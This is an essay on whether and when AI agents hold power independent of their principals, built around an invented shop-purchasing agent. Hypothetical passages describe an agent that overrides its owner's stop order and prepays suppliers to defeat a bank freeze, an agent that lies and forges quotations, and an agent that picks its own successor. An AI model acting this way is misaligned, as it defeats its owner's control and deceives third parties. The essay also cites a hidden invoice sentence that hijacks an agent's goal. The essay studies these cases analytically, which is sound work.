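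This criticism applies only partly to List and Pettit, whose second standard of rationality already requires an agent's attitudes to fit one another. Their procedure for the grocery company is the kind of mechanism Shea has in mind, because it stops the board from both dismissing a supplier and renewing his contract. Shea also requires stability over time. A board that always votes on the premises will never contradict itself at a single meeting, but it could dismiss the supplier in March for being late, rehire him in April for being cheap, and dismiss him again in May.

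The danger is greater for the shop's agent than for most companies. Each run of the language model starts from the text it is given, and one run may give most weight to keeping the shelves full while the next gives most weight to the budget. Each order might be sensible by itself, but much of the agent's hold over suppliers comes from warnings, which work only if suppliers expect the agent to act on them. If the agent tells a supplier that it will end his contract after another late delivery, then reorders after the next one because his price has dropped, he will soon learn to ignore its warnings.

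## Persistent goals and independence from a principal

Persistence is an obvious candidate for what turns a tool into a holder of power, because an agent that keeps changing course loses its hold over suppliers. But "persistent goal pursuit" covers at least five abilities: recovering from disturbances, reaching a goal from different starting points, keeping to it over time, finding new ways to reach it, and holding on to it when the principal wants something else. The first two are not enough, since an office thermostat has both and holds no power over anyone.

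### What persistence consists of

Babcock and McShea (2024), in *Agency as Internal Control*, define the two simplest abilities, following the philosopher Ernest Nagel. Persistence, in Nagel's narrow sense, is a tendency to return to a path after something knocks the system off it. Plasticity is a tendency to find that path from many starting points. A dung beetle shows both when it has to get a ball of dung away from the pile before other beetles steal it. It keeps to its course over stones and through grass, and it gets away whichever side of the pile it starts from. It steers by polarized light in the sky, and when researchers fitted beetles with small shields that hid the sky, the beetles could not find their way.

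Even simple systems can have both abilities. McShea (2012), in *Upper-directed systems*, attributes them to thermostats and torpedoes, and McShea (2023) adds most evolutionary trends. Babcock and McShea even credit a rock falling down a well with a minimal kind of goal-directedness, though with hardly any agency, because in their view a system is an agent to the extent that what guides it is internal. They illustrate this with two swimmers. A rip current carries one away from the shore however hard she fights it, while the other swims out to escape the noise of children. Both move steadily away from the beach, but only the second is guided by something inside her, her wish for quiet.

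Internal guidance may be enough for some kind of agency, but it isn't enough for power. *How Organisms Gained Causal Independence and How It Might Be Quantified* defines a goal as a specific piece of information embodied in a system, such as the set point someone has programmed into a thermostat. If an employer changes the set point from 18 degrees to 21, the thermostat maintains 21 just as reliably. This persistence makes the employer's control over the staff's working conditions more dependable, but it gives the thermostat no control over them.

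Keeping to a goal over time takes more than this. The philosopher Michael Bratman argued that people do it by forming intentions, not just by having desires. Someone can want a holiday for years and do nothing about it. Once she intends to take one in June, she keeps that intention unless she finds a reason to reconsider, and it leads her to form others, such as the intention to book a flight. A thermostat only compares the present temperature with a number, but the shop's agent can note on Monday that it will order soap on Friday, and treat the money for the soap as already spent when it buys rice on Tuesday.

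Plasticity is easy to confuse with the ability to find new means. A thermostat can call for heat from any starting temperature, but it can't switch to an electric heater if the boiler breaks. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung distinguishes habitual from goal-directed control. Under habitual control, a system has learned which actions tend to work in which situations. Under goal-directed control, it represents how valuable various outcomes are and which actions lead to them, and it picks the action with the highest expected value. Psychologists separate the two with devaluation experiments. An animal learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenters then make the food unattractive, for example by pairing it with illness. The animal keeps pressing if it acts out of habit, but presses less if it was pressing to get the food. A system with only habits has little ability to find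 another action when its usual one stops working.

A system can do all of this and still drop its goal as soon as its owner tells it to. Keeping a goal against the principal's wishes is a separate ability, and improving the other abilities can strengthen or weaken it. For example, *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* describes artificial systems that keep their goals coherent under disturbance by changing their actions and, when necessary, the goals themselves. Such an agent might stop pursuing what its owner asked for without being told to stop.

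Outlasting the principal's wishes isn't enough either. A speed bump goes on slowing cars after the council has decided that it was a mistake.

### Varying the owner's wishes and the agent's goal

Brey's formula for delegation concerns what the principal intended when she set the system up, and doesn't cover what happens if she later changes her mind or the system comes to aim at something else. One can build a test for these cases from his formula, though Brey doesn't propose one. The test is to change the principal's wishes and the system's goal separately and see which the outcome follows.

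1. The principal changes her mind about the outcome and tells the system so in the usual way. (She has to tell it, since even a loyal human buyer would carry on if she kept her new wishes to herself.)
2. Someone changes the system's goal while the principal's wishes stay the same.
3. If the outcome did not change in step 1, the principal tries other ways of getting what she now wants, and an observer watches whether the system changes its methods in response.

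The first two steps have four possible results:

| Does the outcome change with the principal's wishes? | Does it change with the system's goal alone? | What decides the outcome | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The principal's wishes | An owner who checks and corrects every order |
| Yes | Yes | The principal's wishes, through a goal she can set | An office thermostat |
| No | No | Neither | A speed bump that the council regrets |
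| No | Yes | The system's goal, at least for now | An agent that goes on buying after its owner has told it to stop |

The third step is needed for cases like a lost key. If the employer can no longer open the box that protects the thermostat and now wants 21 degrees, the room stays at 18, although it would warm up if someone broke the box open and changed the set point. Judging by the table, the thermostat's goal decides the outcome, even though it is the lock that stops her. She can call an electrician, and the thermostat will do nothing to prevent the repair.

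To illustrate the test with invented figures, the shop's owner puts 10,000 dollars into an account and tells the agent to buy the supplies the shop needs this quarter. After three weeks, the agent has spent 3,600 dollars. Nobody can tell yet whose goal the spending follows, because the owner and the agent are both aiming for full shelves.

An employee could edit the agent's notes so that it aims for the lowest prices instead, while the owner still wants full shelves. If cheap soap and half-empty shelves follow, the agent's goal was affecting the outcome. If the same boxes arrive as before, perhaps because suppliers are filling standing orders, the goal had no effect, even if it had seemed to explain the deliveries well.

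Suppose the employee leaves the notes alone, and the owner decides to close for rebuilding and tells the agent to buy nothing more. If the agent stops, the 6,400 dollars stay in the account, and her wishes have determined what happens to all of it. If it instead spends another 2,000 before she notices and asks the bank to freeze the remaining 4,400, the agent's goal has determined what happened to the 2,000 and her wishes have determined what happened to the rest. In a worse version, the bank writes to confirm the freeze, and the agent reads the letter and quickly pays the 4,400 to suppliers in advance. It has now changed its methods to keep its goal against her will, and it has controlled the whole 6,400. A supplier would then be right to care more about the agent's goal than about the owner's wishes.

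An owner's wishes can also conflict over time. In January she might tell the agent to keep the shop stocked through December, even if she panics and orders it to stop. If it then ignores her order to stop, it isn't acting independently, because it would have obeyed that order if she hadn't given the earlier instruction. The test has to vary the January instruction as well as the later order.

An agent's obedience in a single trial proves less than its disobedience would, because power is an ability and, as Bales says, someone can have it without ever using it. An agent that stops buying soap when told to might behave differently if its owner proposed to delete it. Finding out would require a trial of that sort or some knowledge of what goes on inside the agent.

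### Three ways in which delegation fails

When a delegate produces a result that its principal didn't want, the result may be a side effect, a malfunction or something the delegate was aiming at. The shop's agent might buy so much soap that the local wholesaler runs out and a rival shop has none to sell, which is a side effect. It might read "100 bars" as "100 cases" and spend $9,000, which is a malfunction. Or it might aim to deceive a supplier, lying about a competitor's price so that he lowers his own.

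An observer can often tell these apart by preventing the unwanted result and watching what the agent does. If the rival shop finds soap elsewhere, the agent does nothing, because the rival's supply played no part in its choice. If the owner cancels the 100 cases, the agent doesn't order them again. But if the supplier doubts the story about the competitor and keeps his price the same, an agent that wanted a lower price will try something else, perhaps forging a quotation.

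Only the lie suggests a new holder of power. Side effects and malfunctions can do much more damage than a lie to a soap supplier, but in those cases nothing is choosing how to affect people in order to get a result. This agrees with Brey's verdict on the fountain, whereas the lie is closer to what he calls manipulation. The owner also wants lower prices, so her wishes explain part of what happened, but not why the supplier now believes something false. If the agent stops lying when she forbids it, it did have power over the supplier, but only briefly, and her instruction was enough to end it.

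A malfunction is harder to distinguish from an unwanted aim when the fault lies in the goal itself. A torpedo that homes in on the loudest propeller nearby might turn towards the ship that fired it. The crew would call this a malfunction, but the torpedo's guidance is working normally. It corrects for the waves and can find its target from any angle, and it follows its own target rather than the crew's wishes. If the crew stop the engines, though, it has no other way to find the ship.

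A foundation with a badly drafted charter may spend decades pursuing something its founder never wanted, and its staff will find new ways to do so when the old ones fail. Its applicants depend on it just as they would if the charter had been drafted correctly. Similarly, a bug may explain how an AI system got the wrong goal, but it doesn't show that the system is merely an instrument, because the system may still be able to pursue that goal in ways nobody planned.

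### Recommender systems

Recommender systems are a hard case because they seem to work against the people who use them, and no one at the company chooses what any particular user sees. In *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, Crook scores a system that picks videos on a site like YouTube on eight dimensions of agency. Developers train the system by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for choices that make people watch for longer. It scores high on goal-directedness because its training adjusts everything in it towards a single objective. It scores low on autonomy because it acts only in response to users, and very low on reflexivity, the ability to reflect on its own goals.

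Crook calls a system adversarial to a person if it behaves as though it were maximizing a score that depends on her acting against her higher-order goals. These are goals that people choose on reflection and pursue over time, such as staying healthy. A viewer who meant to be asleep by eleven and is still watching at one has acted against such a goal, and the recommender has scored higher because of it. Crook cites research that links recommender systems to excessive viewing, and suggests that people fail to protect themselves because a list of videos doesn't look like an agent. A runner who meets a growling dog, by contrast, slows down or takes another route. Crook admits there is only suggestive evidence so far that viewers would be more careful if they recognized what they were dealing with.

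A system can be adversarial in this sense and still be an instrument. The definition concerns only effects on behaviour, so a well-placed vending machine might satisfy it for someone on a diet. To test who holds the power, suppose the company retrains the system, rewarding it for videos that viewers are still glad to have watched the next day. If people then watch less and sleep more, the outcome follows the company's wishes, through a goal that the company can set. In that respect the recommender is an instrument, like the thermostat. The company fits Brey's definition of manipulation, which includes getting people to do something without their knowing why one wants them to do it.

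When we say that the recommender "wants" our attention, we may therefore be attributing someone else's goal to it. *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization* describes a similar mistake in biology, the metonymic fallacy of ascribing goal-directedness to a part when only a larger whole has it. Advertisers pay the company for its users' attention, and the recommender is the part of the company that collects it.

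That leaves the effects the company never intended. Suppose angry people watch for longer, and the system has learned to recommend videos that make them angry. As a test, the company could remove the angriest channels. If the system moves on to cookery videos that hold people's attention equally well, the anger was incidental. But if it finds milder-looking videos that make people just as angry, it was using anger as a means, and it has worked around the company's attempt to stop it.

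This is more than a thermostat can do, and it is the strongest evidence for regarding a recommender as a holder of power. Still, the system found a new means to a goal that the company had given it, and the company can end the search by changing what it rewards. Crook points out that the objective developers write down may differ from the one they intend. A company that wants satisfied viewers but can measure only how long they watch will get long viewing times. A badly calibrated thermostat also fails to do what its user intended, but that doesn't give it power over the user. On balance, a recommender is a very flexible instrument and the company holds the power. That conclusion would be much less secure if the company tried to change the objective and couldn't.

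### Loyal officials and discretion

So far, a system has counted as a new holder of power only when it acts against its principal's wishes. The main objection is that loyal people hold power too. A tax inspector who has never disobeyed an instruction can still ruin a business, and the people she inspects treat her with respect. A criterion that requires disobedience would imply that she has no power.

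The inspector's power over taxpayers doesn't seem to depend on her ability to disobey, though one could argue that this ability gives her some independence even if she never uses it. Suppose a shop's buyer were so devoted to the owner that she would never go against the owner's wishes. Suppliers would still send the buyer samples and ask after her family, because she decides who gets the orders.

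The objection is sound, and it shows that discretion can be enough. A system has discretion when its instructions leave several outcomes open, its principal would accept any of them, and the system's own priorities determine which one comes about. Suppose two firms offer the same soap at the same price, and a shop's owner doesn't mind which of them her buyer chooses for a 10,000 dollar order. We can apply the test within the range she has left open by keeping her wishes fixed and changing only the buyer's priorities. If the order goes to one firm when the buyer cares most about punctuality and to the other when the buyer cares most about packaging, the buyer's priorities have decided something that matters a great deal to both firms. The same applies if the buyer is software. If it favours suppliers who answer messages quickly, suppliers have a reason to answer quickly, although the owner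 never asked for that.

This definition has to exclude random devices such as dice and lotteries. A lottery can also settle a question its organizers left open, but it has no goal or priorities that anyone could vary, and nobody can gain its favour. Dung gives the similar case of a robot that moves entirely at random, which may depend on nobody but isn't pursuing anything.

The definition also has to exclude systems that merely work out an answer. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin compared two orders that a sergeant might receive. If his lieutenant tells him to take his five most experienced men on patrol, he must use judgement, but the order sets a standard by which his choice is right or wrong. If the lieutenant tells him to take any five men, the choice is his. A recommender told to find the video that a user will watch for longest has the first kind of order, because there is a right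 answer even though nobody knows it in advance. The shop's agent often has the second kind, because "keep the shelves full" doesn't specify how much a late delivery should count against a low price. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) lists the ability to interpret underspecified objectives like this one among the marks of its highest level of goal complexity.

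A goal that came from someone else may still be the system's own, as Dennett's robot showed. This is a reply to critics who would say that any discretion the agent has belongs to the company that trained it, because its priorities came from training. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, observe that people still set most of the goals of AI systems, and that the systems are free only to form sub-goals and carry out plans. They don't think agency requires goals to come from outside, since people and animals revise their own. Even freedom over sub-goals can matter a lot to a supplier, because an agent told to keep the shelves full can decide whether to buy from him.

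A system that has only discretion keeps its power for as long as its principal allows. An owner who lets an agent choose her supplier can take that choice back, or give the agent a rule that settles it. She cannot simply do this if the agent is independent. A supplier may hardly notice the difference, since he has to please the agent for now in either case, but the owner will notice it when she wants something different from what the agent is pursuing.

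One system can therefore be both an instrument and a holder of power, as police officers are, because these terms describe its relation to particular people and outcomes. If an owner tells her agent to drop one of three late suppliers and lets it choose, she causes a supplier to lose a contract, and the agent determines which one. Both may have exercised power over that supplier through a single message.

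### Thresholds and degrees

Discretion can be wide or narrow, and a system can resist its principal for an afternoon or for years. Perhaps, then, there is no line between instruments and holders of power, only more and less. Several recent accounts of AI take this approach to agency in general. Dung scores systems on five dimensions:

- **Goal-directedness:** seeking out certain states in many situations and maintaining them against disturbance.
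- **Autonomy:** functioning without intentional intervention from outside.
- **Efficacy:** affecting the world without anyone else's mediation.
- **Planning:** making decisions that depend on one another, over long periods.
- **Intentionality:** acting for reasons, which probably includes being able to reflect on them.

Scores can be high on some criteria and low on others. A person with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only by moving her eyes, scores high on everything except efficacy. A language model without tools has a goal in a weak sense, predicting text, but does nothing until someone prompts it and affects the world only through its readers.

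Kasirzadeh and Gabriel assess agency by autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Their autonomy scale, adapted from one for self-driving cars, runs from complete dependence on the principal to the ability to perform all tasks without oversight or control. They measure efficacy by combining how much a system can change with how consequential its surroundings are, so a system with slight control over physical objects gets the same score as one with moderate control in a setting where it can act only through people who carry out its suggestions. Chai and Railton list seven capacities, including learning and decision-making. Their account is the most generous, and they see little reason to deny that a robot vacuum cleaner is an agent of a sort, as long as we remember how limited it is.

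In *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) argue for a threshold of agency, against John Symons and Syed Abumusab, who think it is more useful for AI ethics to describe agency in dimensions and degrees. They define an agent as a system that things can be *up to*. It can be up to a cat whether it pushes a glass off the table, but it isn't up to a Mars rover whether it explores. What is up to an agent depends on its surroundings, the range of things it can do, and its accessible history, meaning what it has learned and achieved as an individual. They say that single-celled organisms react as their kind does, not as their own experience has taught them. Bacteria, which enactivists treat as a standard example of an agent, therefore fall below the threshold.

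They conclude that the language models of 2024 were not yet agents. They suggest that someone might build one by combining an architecture from a simulation of human characters with modules like those of Coscientist, a system that uses a language model for scientific research. The simulated characters remember their past and plan their day. The shop's agent keeps notes on late suppliers, so it has at least the beginnings of its own history.

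The main reason given for wanting a threshold is practical. People rely on machines but trust agents, and they keep fail-safes on anything that only resembles an agent. This argument is weaker than it looks, because trust also comes in degrees. A business owner may let a new human buyer spend $500 in her first month, $2,000 by the summer and $10,000 after a year, while asking for receipts throughout.

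The two sides are also closer than they appear, because some of the graded accounts set a threshold below which something, such as a speed bump, is not an agent at all. Dung holds that a system without minimal goal-directedness is not an agent, whatever else it does. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say the same of anything that doesn't pursue a goal.

For power, it seems best to combine the two approaches. A system can hold power only if it has a goal it can pursue by new means, and if something that matters to other people depends on that goal or on the system's priorities, not just on the principal's wishes. Its power is a matter of degree, and in the budget example part of it could be counted in dollars. Some cases will have no definite answer, such as a junior clerk whose manager overrules her about half the time.

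Autonomy scores are a poor guide to independence from a principal because they conflate working without help with refusing to yield. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel write that full autonomy entails the loss of the principal's control. That follows if full autonomy means that nobody can control the system, but not if it means only that the system doesn't need anyone to control it. An experienced buyer may work for years without supervision, though the owner can still dismiss her at any time. A much less capable agent might need help with every second order and still keep buying soap after the owner had told it to stop.

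## Which part of an AI system could be the holder

An agent that keeps buying soap after its owner has told it to stop has to be one thing that lasts from her order to the next purchase. Nobody asks which thing that is when the buyer is human. In *The Pando Problem*, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit points out that when we read that Reinhold Messner reached the summit of Everest, we don't wonder whether his body, his mind or his motivation got there, because in people these go together. The parts of an AI system can be separate. The shop's software includes a model's weights, a series of separate runs, the polite character who seems to write the letters, and a program with a notes file and the login for a bank account. Other copies of the same model are working for other people at the same time. *How to Count AIs*, a law article on liability, adds that even a "single" agent is often an ensemble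 of instances based on several models.

To hold power, a part of an AI system must keep its goal, and the means to pursue it, long enough for someone to depend on what it does. Most philosophers who discuss this ask instead which part, if any, has a mind, or which could be harmed.

### The weights and the single run

The weights last longest, since a developer can store them for years and ordinary use doesn't change them. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, denies that they are what we talk to. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, report his three reasons: a model is an abstract function that need not be running anywhere, it doesn't change during a conversation, and it behaves so differently in different contexts that no coherent description fits it.

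The point about different contexts matters most for power. Suppose the soap supplier's sales agent runs on the same weights as the shop's agent. When the two haggle, one gains what the other loses, and it would be odd to say that the weights had both won and lost. Weights could carry a goal if training had given them one that showed up in every run, whatever the task. Even then, they would need a run to act on the goal and access to somebody's account to spend money.

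The hardware is a worse candidate. One step of a conversation may run in New York and the next in Texas, while a single chip processes many conversations at once.

That leaves the single run, which Beckmann and Butlin call a virtual instance. It is the model as it works through one conversation, on whatever machines are available. Jonathan Birch, another philosopher, thinks that even within one conversation each step is a separate event, connected to the previous one only by the transcript, and that the companion who seems to be present throughout is an illusion.

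Beckmann and Butlin reply that much more than the transcript connects the steps. For each word or piece of a word, the model stores a set of index entries and the information they point to. When it reaches a later word, it searches these entries and uses the information from the relevant ones. Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model by current standards, has 80 layers with 8 sets of entries each, so at the 101st word it draws on 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 links to earlier words. Some of these links carry something like an intention. When researchers asked Anthropic's model Claude to rhyme with a line ending in "grab it", a representation of "rabbit" became active before Claude had begun the new line, and it steered the line towards that ending.

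This is a good answer to Birch about what happens within a run. A run could hold power briefly, as a robber holds power over a bank clerk for five minutes. But a run that warns a supplier on Monday has usually ended by the time he delivers late on Thursday. The same model can later rebuild nearly the same internal states, but only by rereading the full transcript.

Chalmers favours the thread, a series of runs in which each takes over the conversation from the last. *Are LLMs Persisting Interlocutors?* explains that he compares it to the shopping cart on Amazon's website. Many machines around the world keep track of the cart's contents, but people still accept that the cart exists. A thread can last for months, but it consists only of a conversation, which doesn't give the shop's agent the means to pay anyone.

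### The character

People who use a model for long enough come to recognize its manner and values, and may think of these as the individual they are dealing with. There is some evidence of a mechanism behind this. Beckmann and Butlin describe a study in which Lu and colleagues had three models play 275 roles, from analyst to ghost, and recorded the models' internal activity. In one model, four dimensions, out of more than 4,000 available, accounted for 70 percent of the variation among the roles. The dimension that accounted for the most variation ran from roles close to the usual helpful assistant to roles far from it.

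Beckmann and Butlin then ran their own small experiment on a conversation in which a model had drifted into claiming to be conscious. They altered only the stored entries from the model's earlier replies, shifting them towards the assistant character. When asked who it was, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" all ten times without the change and a language model all ten times with it. The result, which they call preliminary, suggests that a run maintains its character partly by drawing on its earlier behaviour.

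They draw two further candidates for what a mind is from such findings. The first is the stretch of a run during which a single character is active, so a conversation that drifts far enough would contain two minds in succession. The second is the machinery in the model that produces a given character, wherever that character appears.

Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, argue that the character is outside the model and arises between the user and the model as each tries to predict the other. They consider it real in Dennett's sense, because attributing beliefs and desires to it is the only efficient way to predict how the conversation will go. Several models can therefore take turns sustaining one character.

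Recognizing a character is different from identifying an individual. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) similarly argues that research on flattery in language models can find a way to turn a trait up or down without showing where one mind ends and another begins. The shop's agent and the supplier's agent might both be patient and honest, yet they would have no money or plans in common. A character keeps its values from one session to the next, but it can't continue its earlier work unless something has recorded what it was doing.

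### The whole system, and groups of copies

The model together with its program, notes, tools and logins can keep both a goal and the means to pursue it. When a run ends, the instructions remain on the disk and the money remains in the bank, but anything the run worked out and didn't write down is lost. A commenter on *The Pando Problem* said that the parts of such a system leave notes for later runs, may use different models, and perhaps resemble an organization more than a person.

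The system's notes can also make it weaker. *The Artificial Self*, a paper on how AI systems might understand their own identity, describes what happens when someone can rewind a conversation. If the AI refuses a request and explains why, the person can go back and use that explanation against a version of the AI that doesn't know it refused. Suppliers can't do this to the shop's agent, but the owner can. If she tells it about her plan to close and dislikes its response, she can restore last week's notes and approach it differently. The agent may therefore have considerable power over suppliers but very little over her.

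Kulveit's title refers to Pando, a grove of about 47,000 genetically identical aspens in Utah that share one root system. Whether Pando is one individual depends on what we want to know, and he thinks the same is true of a model's many copies. The copies may cooperate without exchanging messages, because each can predict what the others will do from what it would do itself. He illustrates how hard it is for such copies to compete by suggesting that you hold a toothpick in each hand and try to make the two duel, which is difficult because you know too much about what each hand will do next.

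He also compares AI systems to European colonizers, who reshaped continents without a single shared intention. But the comparison shows that many holders of power can produce a large combined effect without forming a single holder. For copies to hold power as a group, they would need something like the procedures that List and Pettit require of organizations, or at least shared records and a common purpose. The two agents haggling over soap have the same weights but no shared records or common purpose.

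| Candidate | What persists | What disappears when a session ends | Can goals and resources carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The trained network | Nothing | Only goals that came from training; no resources |
| Single run | Its stored states, until it ends | Everything not recorded elsewhere | No |
| Character | Values and manner | What it was doing, and for whom | General values can; resources can't |
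| Model with software and memory | Instructions, notes, tools and logins | Plans that no run wrote down | Yes |
| Group of cooperating copies | The group, while some members continue | Whatever one copy knew and didn't share | Yes, if they share records or accounts |

### The argument from an identity crisis

Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents*, would also reject the whole system as the holder. They argue that language-model agents struggle to meet any criteria of agency, because all such criteria presuppose that we can pick out the agent and find it again. They divide this into four conditions: an observer must be able to tell the agent from its surroundings, it must remain the same agent from one moment to the next, it must remain the same agent across separate sessions, and its aims, actions and descriptions must not contradict one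 another.

They trace the failure to four features of language models:

- **Statelessness:** the model keeps no record of one exchange when it begins the next.
- **Stochasticity:** it chooses words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers.
- **Semantic sensitivity:** a small change in wording can produce a large change in behaviour.
- **Linguistic intermediation:** the model receives only descriptions of the world, broken into pieces of text, and something may be lost in the description.

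Perrier and Bennett don't think adding software solves the problem. A memory file doesn't change the model, which just reads more text each time and may contradict what it reads. When two agents share a model and some of their files, it is unclear whether they are two agents or one. Tool use leaves useful records, but the model still decides when to use a tool by generating text, and a cleverly phrased message can mislead it. Perrier and Bennett suspect that versatile systems can't avoid these weaknesses, since a system held rigidly to one identity would be less able to adapt. They recommend measuring how stable an agent's identity is before, during and after its use.

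Their argument often moves from a feature of the model to a conclusion about the system that contains it. Like a model, a computer's processor retains very little without its memory, yet the computer keeps our files. Random word choice also matters less than they suggest. If the shop's agent writes a different letter each time and the soap always comes, its aim was steady. Dennett's test would detect that steadiness, which is one reason to doubt that the crisis arises on every theory of agency. The directors of a large company also rely on linguistic intermediation, since they learn most of what they know about the company from documents.

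Semantic sensitivity is a more serious problem. If a supplier can hide a sentence in an invoice that makes the agent forget its budget and order a thousand cases of soap, the agent's goal lasts only until somebody rewrites it, and whoever can rewrite it in effect holds the agent's power. People also fall for fraud, but a buyer tricked into one bad order usually still wants what she wanted before. How often a given agent loses its goal this way has to be measured. Perrier and Bennett say that the extent of the problem is largely an empirical question, and most of the studies they cite date from 2024 or earlier.

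Perrier and Bennett also accept that companies meet the identity conditions without having bodies, because stable practices such as the law keep track of them. If so, an AI agent's identity might likewise depend on bank records, logs and contracts rather than on anything inside the model. Perrier and Bennett don't explain why such practices could give a company a stable identity but not a piece of software.

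### When a different model takes over

Suppose the shop's agent has $6,400 in its account and has written in its notes: "Keep the shelves full. Told the soap supplier on 3 May that one more late delivery ends his contract." The model's developer then withdraws the model, and the owner connects one from another company, giving it the same notes and login. When the soap is late on 20 May, the new model reads the notes and ends the contract.

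Beckmann and Butlin would say that a new mind has taken over. One model can't use another's stored entries, so even with a full transcript the new model has to reread everything and form its own states. If the switch had come in the middle of the line about the rabbit, they suggest, the new model might have finished it with "habit". Similarly, if the shop's old model meant to give the supplier one more chance but never wrote that down, the new model could drop the supplier without knowing about the plan.

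Chalmers's thread can survive a change of model, provided the new model takes over the conversation. A few lines of notes are a much weaker connection than a conversation, and he might not accept them as enough. Keeling and Street's character could also survive the change if the same beliefs and desires still predicted what the letters would say.

Birch offers the analogy of a doctor who tells his patients they will no longer have to see someone different at every appointment, because he is leaving full transcripts that will make each successor the same doctor. Keeling and Street answer that two runs of one model are exact duplicates, unlike two doctors. That reply works when a model hands over to itself. In the shop, however, the successor is a different model with different training, so Birch seems to be right that notes don't make it the same individual.

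Very little changed for the supplier, though, because the warning still stood and cost him his contract. His position is like that of a taxpayer whose inspector retires and hands his file to another. Any private understanding he had with the old inspector is now worthless, but he still owes the same debt to the same tax authority. The new inspector has taken over the old one's discretion, but the authority still holds the power it held before.

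The owner could find out how much of the shop agent's power has changed hands in this way. In an invented example, she gives both models the same notes and the same twenty past decisions, and they agree on seventeen. When she changes the aim in the notes from full shelves to low prices, both models change fourteen of those seventeen in the same way. Those fourteen depend on the goal in the notes, which remained when the old model was replaced. The other three may be choices that any competent buyer would make. In the three decisions on which the models disagreed from the start, the old model chose firms that answered quickly and the new one chooses firms with sturdy packaging, so a supplier who spent a year answering messages within the hour now has to meet the new model's criterion instead.

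For Kulveit, the closest human parallel to a character that moves to another model is the tulku, a child whom Tibetan Buddhists recognize as a reincarnated lama. People tell the child what he did in his previous life and introduce themselves as his old friends, and he may grow into the role. Similarly, the new model reads in its notes that it has warned the supplier, and the supplier replies as if the new model had sent the warning.

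The law decides who holds an office, so an inspector's signature loses its authority when she retires. The shop agent's login, however, works for anyone who has it. If the owner gave the notes and the login to two models at once, both would continue as the shop's agent and could spend the same $6,400 on conflicting orders. Suzuki's blockchain agent avoids this problem because its record can't split into two histories once the network has confirmed it. But it also rejects any new weights, so it can never have a successor.

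In the shop, the owner chooses the new official, and she could pick a model that is more forgiving about late soap deliveries. If the agent could instead choose its own replacement, and tested several models to find the one that would follow its notes most closely, it would resemble a board of trustees that fills its own vacancies. Such a board can pursue the same purpose for two hundred years, even as its members die and are replaced.

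## What AI systems of 2025 and 2026 have pursued, and for how long

The AI agents that researchers have studied so far run for minutes or days, whereas trustees can keep to one purpose for two hundred years. Researchers have measured the length of the tasks these agents can complete, how much of their ability they put into them, and whether they still follow their instructions after many steps. These measurements provide little evidence about whether an agent would keep a goal against the wishes of the people running it, but an incident in July 2026 provides some.

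### How long a task a system can complete

The best-known figures come from METR, an organization that tests AI models. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it, a time horizon is the length of task at which an agent should succeed with a given reliability, usually 50 percent. The length is the time a human expert needs. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the method. Researchers time people on a set of tasks, run each model about eight times on each task, and fit a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time *t*. Such a curve has the form

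$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a-b\ln t)}}$$

where *a* and *b* are the numbers that best fit the model's results. The 50 percent horizon is the time at which *a* equals *b* ln *t*. Demanding more reliability shortens it considerably. If *b* is 1, a model with a 50 percent horizon of two hours has an 80 percent horizon of half an hour.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reported that the leading models of the time, such as OpenAI's o3, had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and that the longest horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. The tasks then started to become too easy for newer models. METR (2026) warned in a note on the method's limits that the margin of error had been about a factor of two in each direction and was growing. Horizons also vary by kind of work. They are 40 to 100 times shorter when a model has to operate a computer by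 looking at the screen, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take humans. The model may need far less time, so the figure doesn't show that it stayed determined for two hours. More importantly, somebody assigns every task, and the score measures only success at that task. A perfectly obedient system and one with plans of its own could get the same score, because what the principal wants never changes during the test.

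Still, horizons seem to have grown largely because systems have become more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes, and a system would need both to pursue any goal for long. If the shop's agent lost track of every job after an hour, it could hardly keep buying soap for a month against its owner's wishes.

### How much of its ability a system uses

A system may be able to do something well and not take the trouble. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They defined goal-directedness as a system's propensity to use its resources and abilities to achieve a given goal, and measured it as

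$$\mathrm{GD}=\frac{R-R_0}{R^*-R_0}$$

Here *R* is the model's average result, *R*<sub>0</sub> is the result of choosing at random, and *R*\* is the result the model would get if it fully used its abilities. A weak model can therefore score 1 if it fully uses the abilities it has.

The tasks involved towers of simulated blocks. In one, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Each measurement of a block's height was slightly wrong, but the model could measure as often as it liked and take an average. To estimate *R*\*, the researchers first had the model only measure a block and recorded its errors. As an example with invented figures, if random towers average 15 centimetres, and a model with these errors should manage 17 but builds towers of 16, it scores 0.5.

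Most of the eight models, all now old, fell short of full goal-directedness, even with at most five blocks. They often took too few measurements when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Prompts that urged them to try harder helped somewhat. The best two, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, came close to using their full abilities.

In each case the researchers assigned the goal, which ended once the tower was built. A low score could come from carelessness or from an interest in something else, and the formula doesn't distinguish the two. Looking inside the model might. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines behavioural tests with probes, which read information from a network's internal activity. In the behavioural tests, the agent still performed well when researchers rearranged its environment without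 making the task harder. But irrelevant cues that looked like goals affected its behaviour, which suggests it may not keep to one goal in an environment busier than a test.

### Drifting away from an assigned goal

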